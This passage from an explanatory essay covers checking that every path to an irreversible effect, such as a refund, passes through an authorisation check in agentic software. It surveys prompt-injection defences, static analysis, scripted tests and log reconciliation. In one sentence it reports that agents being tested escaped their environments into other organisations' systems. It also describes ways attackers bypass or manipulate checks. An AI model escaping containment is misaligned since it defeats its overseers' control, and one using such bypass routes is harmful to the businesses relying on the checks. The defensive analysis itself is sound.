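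The problem was rarer on the paper's benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with a CaMeL interpreter for each agent, and in none with the separate channels. The benchmark extends AgentDojo, which was designed for single agents, so an attacker who knew about the weakness might succeed more often than 0.2% of the time. The agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

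CaMeL has an advantage over any network filter because it runs inside the application and has access to the whole plan before anything happens. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this access to check rules that involve several steps. One example rule requires a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies examine one call at a time, so a plan without the approval step would fail only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT models every route the plan could take and checks each one against the rule. It describes any route that breaks the rule to the privileged language model, which can then repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

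### When the enforcement layer fails

An outside check is also software that people have to install, configure and update. According to Traefik, a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package that many teams use to route requests to different companies' models, stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys on 24 March 2026.

Traefik takes this as a reason to move controls out of the agent's process, and a separate limit on outbound connections could have stopped stolen keys from leaving. But teams also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a component meant to hold the keys so that agents don't have to. An attacker who takes over a gateway gets every credential in it and can approve their own requests. Under Anderson's third criterion, a team has to verify the whole monitor, which includes every package the gateway loads, and few teams read those packages. The shop can limit the damage by giving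 its gateway a credential that can pay refunds but make no other transfers, and by having the refund service repeat the test against the purchase price.

Isolation can fail too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

A second layer helps only if it can still refuse when the first one fails. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the mediator delivered whatever the guard approved, including what the guard approved by mistake. The shop would have the same problem if its refund service paid every request that carried the gateway's approval. A service that looked up the order itself could refuse an excessive refund even if someone had taken over the gateway.

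### The end-to-end argument

The strongest reason to keep some checks in the application comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which asks which functions belong in a network and which in the programs at its ends. Its main example is a file transfer. A network can check every packet for errors, but the file may still be damaged when one computer reads it from disk or the other writes it. The two programs therefore have to compare the complete file at the end. The network's checks may save time by catching errors early, but they cannot replace this final comparison.

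Similarly, for a refund, the kernel can establish which process is connecting and the gateway can establish which agent sent the request, but whether the shop owes the money depends on the order, earlier refunds and perhaps the condition of the item. An outside check without this information can stop some improper refunds with little effort, but someone who has the information must still make the decision.

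Tran and colleagues reply that the endpoint here is an agent which strangers can manipulate. This is convincing for leaks, but in a refund the agent is only one participant. The refund service is the other endpoint. It has the order records and does not read customers' messages, so the end-to-end argument favours putting `check_refund` there.

The harder cases are those where only the agent has the relevant information. Tran and colleagues want the outside check to decide whether a disclosure is appropriate by considering who is sending the data, who will receive it, whom it concerns, what kind of data it is, and on what terms it may pass from sender to recipient. Login records and databases can supply some of these facts, but others, such as the purpose of the current task, may have to come from the agent. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get a bad request approved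 by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The more an outside check relies on that context, the more it resembles the permission monitor that read the agent's justification.

The shop can still use what the agent reports, provided that a report can only make a decision stricter. If the support agent flags a conversation as suspicious, the gateway can hold the refund for a member of staff, but it should not raise the limit because the agent reports that the customer has a very good reason. An attacker who controls the agent could then delay refunds or suppress warnings, but could not get a larger refund than the gateway would have paid without a report.

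## How can a team find out whether every path is covered?

The shop now has a gateway, a refund service that repeats part of the check, and a list of four callers. The developers wrote that list from memory, so it may be incomplete for the same reason that the sub-agent had no check. It is safer for the team to start by listing each change it could not undo, such as money leaving through the payment provider. For each change, the team then works backward through everything that can cause it until it reaches something outside the software, such as a customer's message or a clock.

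### Coverage on a call graph

A call graph shows which pieces of code can call which others. Coverage also depends on the order in which code runs, so an arrow in the version below means "can run next". The graph shows the shop's code before the shop built the gateway.

```
customer's message -> chat handler -> check_refund -> pay -> provider
customer's message -> chat handler -> sub-agent    -> pay -> provider
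failed payment     -> retry worker -> check_refund -> pay -> provider
nightly timer      -> batch job    -> check_refund -> pay -> provider
```

The items on the left are entry points, where a path begins. A check covers an effect if every path from an entry point to the effect passes through it. A team can test this by deleting the check from the graph and looking for any remaining path from an entry point to the effect.

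With `check_refund` deleted, the second line still leads from a customer's message to the provider. The sub-agent is missing an edge to `check_refund`, but adding one would not be enough, because the sub-agent could still use its old edge to `pay`. The developer also has to remove that old edge, or the refund service has to reject the call.

The graph should end at the provider. If it ends at `pay`, it will leave out a batch job that pays with its own copy of the provider's key. A guardrail that runs in parallel with the agent also shows up as a gap, because the arrow to the payment does not start at the check.

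An agent that can run its own code may add edges after the team has finished drawing. The team should therefore draw an edge from such an agent to everything its process has the credentials and network access to reach, even if the source code never uses that access.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Khan's linter, which reports direct calls to listed functions outside the approved wrapper, is a simple example. If the shop put `pay` on the list, the linter would find the sub-agent's line in seconds.

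It would probably not find a line like this one:

```
tools[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

This is a common way for a harness to run whichever function the model names. The line can run `pay` without containing the word, so the linter misses a kind of call that is central to many agents. It also misses calls inside third-party packages. Khan claims only that the linter makes an accidental bypass less likely.

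Operating-system researchers have tried something more thorough. Linux Security Modules is a framework of authorisation checks, called hooks, inside the Linux kernel. Its developers placed the hooks by hand, close to the operations they protect, which made it hard to tell whether they had missed any. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, set out seven steps for each variable that refers to a protected object, such as a file:

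1. Find the function where the variable first receives its value.
2. Find the sensitive operations on it, and the functions that contain them.
3. Find the function that authorises it.
4. Confirm that any sensitive operations in that same function come after the check.
5. Confirm that nothing gives the variable a new value after the check.
6. Trace every path from the function in step 1 to the functions in step 2.
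7. Confirm that each of these paths contains a check.

They automated the last two steps by labelling variables. Every protected object starts as "unchecked", and passing a hook changes its label to "checked". Functions that perform sensitive operations accept only checked objects. CQUAL, an existing analysis tool, then reports an error wherever an unchecked object could reach one of these functions. The shop could do the same in a language with strict types. If `pay` accepted only an "approved refund", and only `check_refund` could create one, the sub-agent's code would not compile.

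The kernel analysis reported more than 500 errors, most of them false alarms. At least one was a real vulnerability, which was fixed in later kernels. The kernel checked one variable but then operated on another that was supposed to refer to the same object, and the link between the two could change after the check. The shop would have a similar fault if `check_refund` approved an order and `pay` then looked the amount up again.

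The method did not cover global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects, and it assumed that no bug let code reach kernel data by some other route. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between having a check on every path and having the right check. For example, a refund path might confirm the customer's login without comparing the amounts.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a newer checker for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The checker pairs each kind of tool operation with a guard that should accompany it, and warns when it cannot find that guard nearby. It looks mainly for reliability faults, and it accepts an instruction in the prompt as a guard, which would be too lenient for refunds. One missing guard can produce several warnings, so the number of warnings can exceed the number of gaps.

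### Scripted runs

A test can miss a gap if the model behaves well and never uses the uncovered path. For example, Claude Code's shell could reach an internal host, but the model never tried to connect to it. If a script replaces the model, the test makes the attempt every time.

Khan tested agent frameworks this way, using the smallest workflow that contained the control being tested. He defined what would count as a violation before each run, and each tool wrote to a log the moment its action became irreversible. Each test therefore gave a yes-or-no result, and anyone could repeat it without paying for a model.

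For the shop, the script would request a refund of twice the purchase price through each of the four callers, and a dummy payment provider would record what arrived. The team should judge the result by that record, since an error message does not prove that no money left. The team also needs to send one proper refund through each caller, because if the dummy provider were switched off, no improper refund would arrive and the test would seem to have passed. Khan took a similar precaution with Landlock. His script first confirmed that the kernel would block a forbidden write, so the test could not falsely pass on a machine without the feature.

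The script should also request a tool that does not exist, because models sometimes invent tool names. Khan excluded 117 of 1,000 runs of Llama 3.3 70B for this reason when measuring how often models bundled risky calls with harmless ones. The code that handles unknown names is another path that might lead to an effect.

A script cannot test a caller that nobody has listed. Generating test cases at random helps a little, and Khan ran 1,000 random workflows through one framework. But random test cases also start from tools and routes that the tester already knows about.

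### Removing the direct credentials

The team can find callers missing from its list by withdrawing credentials in a test environment. It withdraws every credential that can be used to pay refunds, except those that the gateway and the refund service need, then runs the shop's normal work and checks which callers fail. Any caller that fails was relying on a direct route. If a caller can still pay a refund with no matching entry in the gateway's log, it has a credential that the team overlooked.

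The team can then stop the gateway and run everything again. This is the graph test on real software, with the check deleted, and any refund that still goes through has taken a path around it. Khan ran a small version of this test with SoundGate. When the gate had never been started, the tool's submission failed and its action did not run. The same happened to the next submission after he killed the gate halfway through a session. The tool he used already submitted its actions to the gate, so the test showed that this tool fails closed, but not that every tool submits its actions.

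Removing the key in a test environment misses any code that doesn't run during the test, such as a year-end correction job when the test is in March. It may also miss copies of the key kept elsewhere, such as on one production server or a former contractor's laptop. Replacing the provider's key in production would disable those copies too, but the shop may then learn about a forgotten job from customers who didn't get their money. If a job catches the error and continues, the failure may go unnoticed unless someone compares the job's output with what it should have done.

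### Comparing two logs

Reconciliation uses records of real work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund service recorded 10,000 refunds last month and `check_refund` recorded 9,640 approvals. If each approval is good for one refund, then at least

10,000 − 9,640 = 360

refunds went out unchecked.

The true number may be higher, because some approvals may not belong to any refund that was paid. Let *R* be the set of refunds in the service's log and *C* the set of approvals in the check's log, both identified by a refund number. The number of unchecked refunds is

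|*R*| − |*R* ∩ *C*|,

which can never be less than |*R*| − |*C*|. If 150 of the approvals were for payments that later failed, only 9,490 refunds have a matching approval and 510 are unchecked. The team therefore has to match individual entries instead of subtracting totals. Two logs with 10,000 entries each could still conceal a gap.

Besides having a matching number, the approval must come before the payment, or a late approval will look like a proper one. The amount and recipient must also match. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reviewed 17 published security advisories in which a product had an approval or policy but did something beyond its scope. In five of them, a script, setting or similar item changed after the approval. In the other twelve, the product did more than the approval had named, displayed or recorded, and no such change was needed. The review excluded actions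 that had no approval at all, so it doesn't show how common those are.

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, logged the authorisation checks and sensitive operations of a running Linux kernel. They had no complete specification of which operation needed which check, so they assumed that the developers had placed most hooks correctly and treated exceptions as probable mistakes. For example, they expected the same operation in the same system call with the same inputs to have passed the same checks, whichever path the kernel took to it. They found three bugs in the file-system hooks, which developers have since fixed. The method covers only code that runs during the test, and it would presumably miss a check that was absent everywhere, because there would be no inconsistency to detect.

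Reconciliation depends on a second record that does not come from the software being checked. The refund service's log will not contain a refund that the batch job paid with its own key, so the provider's monthly statement is a better source. Some effects have no such record. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), researchers needed to know whether coding agents had read files containing the answers to their test. Codex's sandbox blocked writing and network access but not reading outside the project, so for Codex an audit of the logs was the only check. The audit paired 80,403 agent actions with their outputs and found four cases where the output included the researchers' answer files. It could not show which files a program had opened after an agent started it.

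Even with perfect records, reconciliation finds only paths that somebody has already used. The shop would learn about an improper refund only after paying it, and would learn nothing about a gap that no customer has used yet.

### Why a benchmark score does not measure coverage

A guardrail's benchmark score cannot replace these tests, because most benchmarks send every case through the guardrail, which fixes *p* in the earlier formula at 1.

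In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail whose decisions provably follow a formal policy. On simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, agents executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the policy without the guardrail and none with it. The zero is almost automatic, because the same policy blocked the calls and defined what counted as a violation. A separate language model, judging the conversations against the original written rules, found a broken rule in 5.6% of them with the guardrail, compared with 9.7% without it. Sankar and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that whoever builds the system must ensure that each action is intercepted before it takes effect.

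Replaying old conversations can expose an overly strict rule before it goes live, but it has the same limit. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned written policies into rules and ran the rules over recorded sessions of an unguarded agent. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in sessions where the agent had done its job correctly. The recordings contain only calls that the agent made through the benchmark's own tools, so they could not reveal other paths, such as a nightly batch job.

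A benchmark could measure coverage if it started each case at one of the application's real entry points and took the result from the payment provider's records. But it would test only one shop, so other shops could learn very little from its score.

### Missing checks in published agent code

Researchers have begun to count missing checks in real agents. This is difficult because, as Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, "a missing check leaves no trace in the code". Someone who reads the code first tends to accept its omissions.

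Their study covers 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI. For each place, one AI agent read the code and described what the call was supposed to achieve, but not how. A second agent, given only this description, listed the checks the task needed. A third listed the checks the code contained, and the researchers compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the intermediate results.

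| Finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Model outputs that decide what the program does next, or are run as code | 48% |
| Of those, outputs that no person sees | 73% |
| Places with some check both before and after the call | 82% |
| Needed checks that were absent, incomplete, too weak or too late | 63% |
| Places that had every check they needed | 5.3% |

Most developers had written checks, but the checks often tested the wrong thing. STORM, a research agent, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer beginning with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". Any other reply, including a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer, counts as approval.

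The 63% figure overstates the security risk because it includes checks that exist but cover only some cases, and many of the faults would only make an answer worse. Of 1,697 unmet checks, Weng and colleagues found 114 whose absence could let a bad reply cause real harm. They grouped these into 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 with a live model. A small code change stopped all 38. The live tests used one model and at most ten wordings per fault, so a more persistent attacker might trigger some of the other 22.

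A framework may not supply the missing check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for a fixed rule that checks a tool call's actual arguments before the call runs and blocks it unless the rule permits it. None of the three had such a rule, and all left it to developers to add one. The audit did not test any live service and does not call this a vulnerability. A shop that passes model-written refund amounts straight to such a toolkit would still have to add `check_refund` itself.

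A team that starts from effects may face a long list. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) scanned 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 operations that might matter for security, about 356 per repository. These are candidates for inspection, not vulnerabilities, and many may already have a guard. Few teams could trace that many by hand, so it makes sense to start with the few that move money, delete data or send messages to outsiders.

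Weng and colleagues worked in the other direction, following each model call's output forwards. This suits a study of what programs do with a model's replies, but it would have missed the shop's batch job, which can pay thousands of refunds a night without calling a model.
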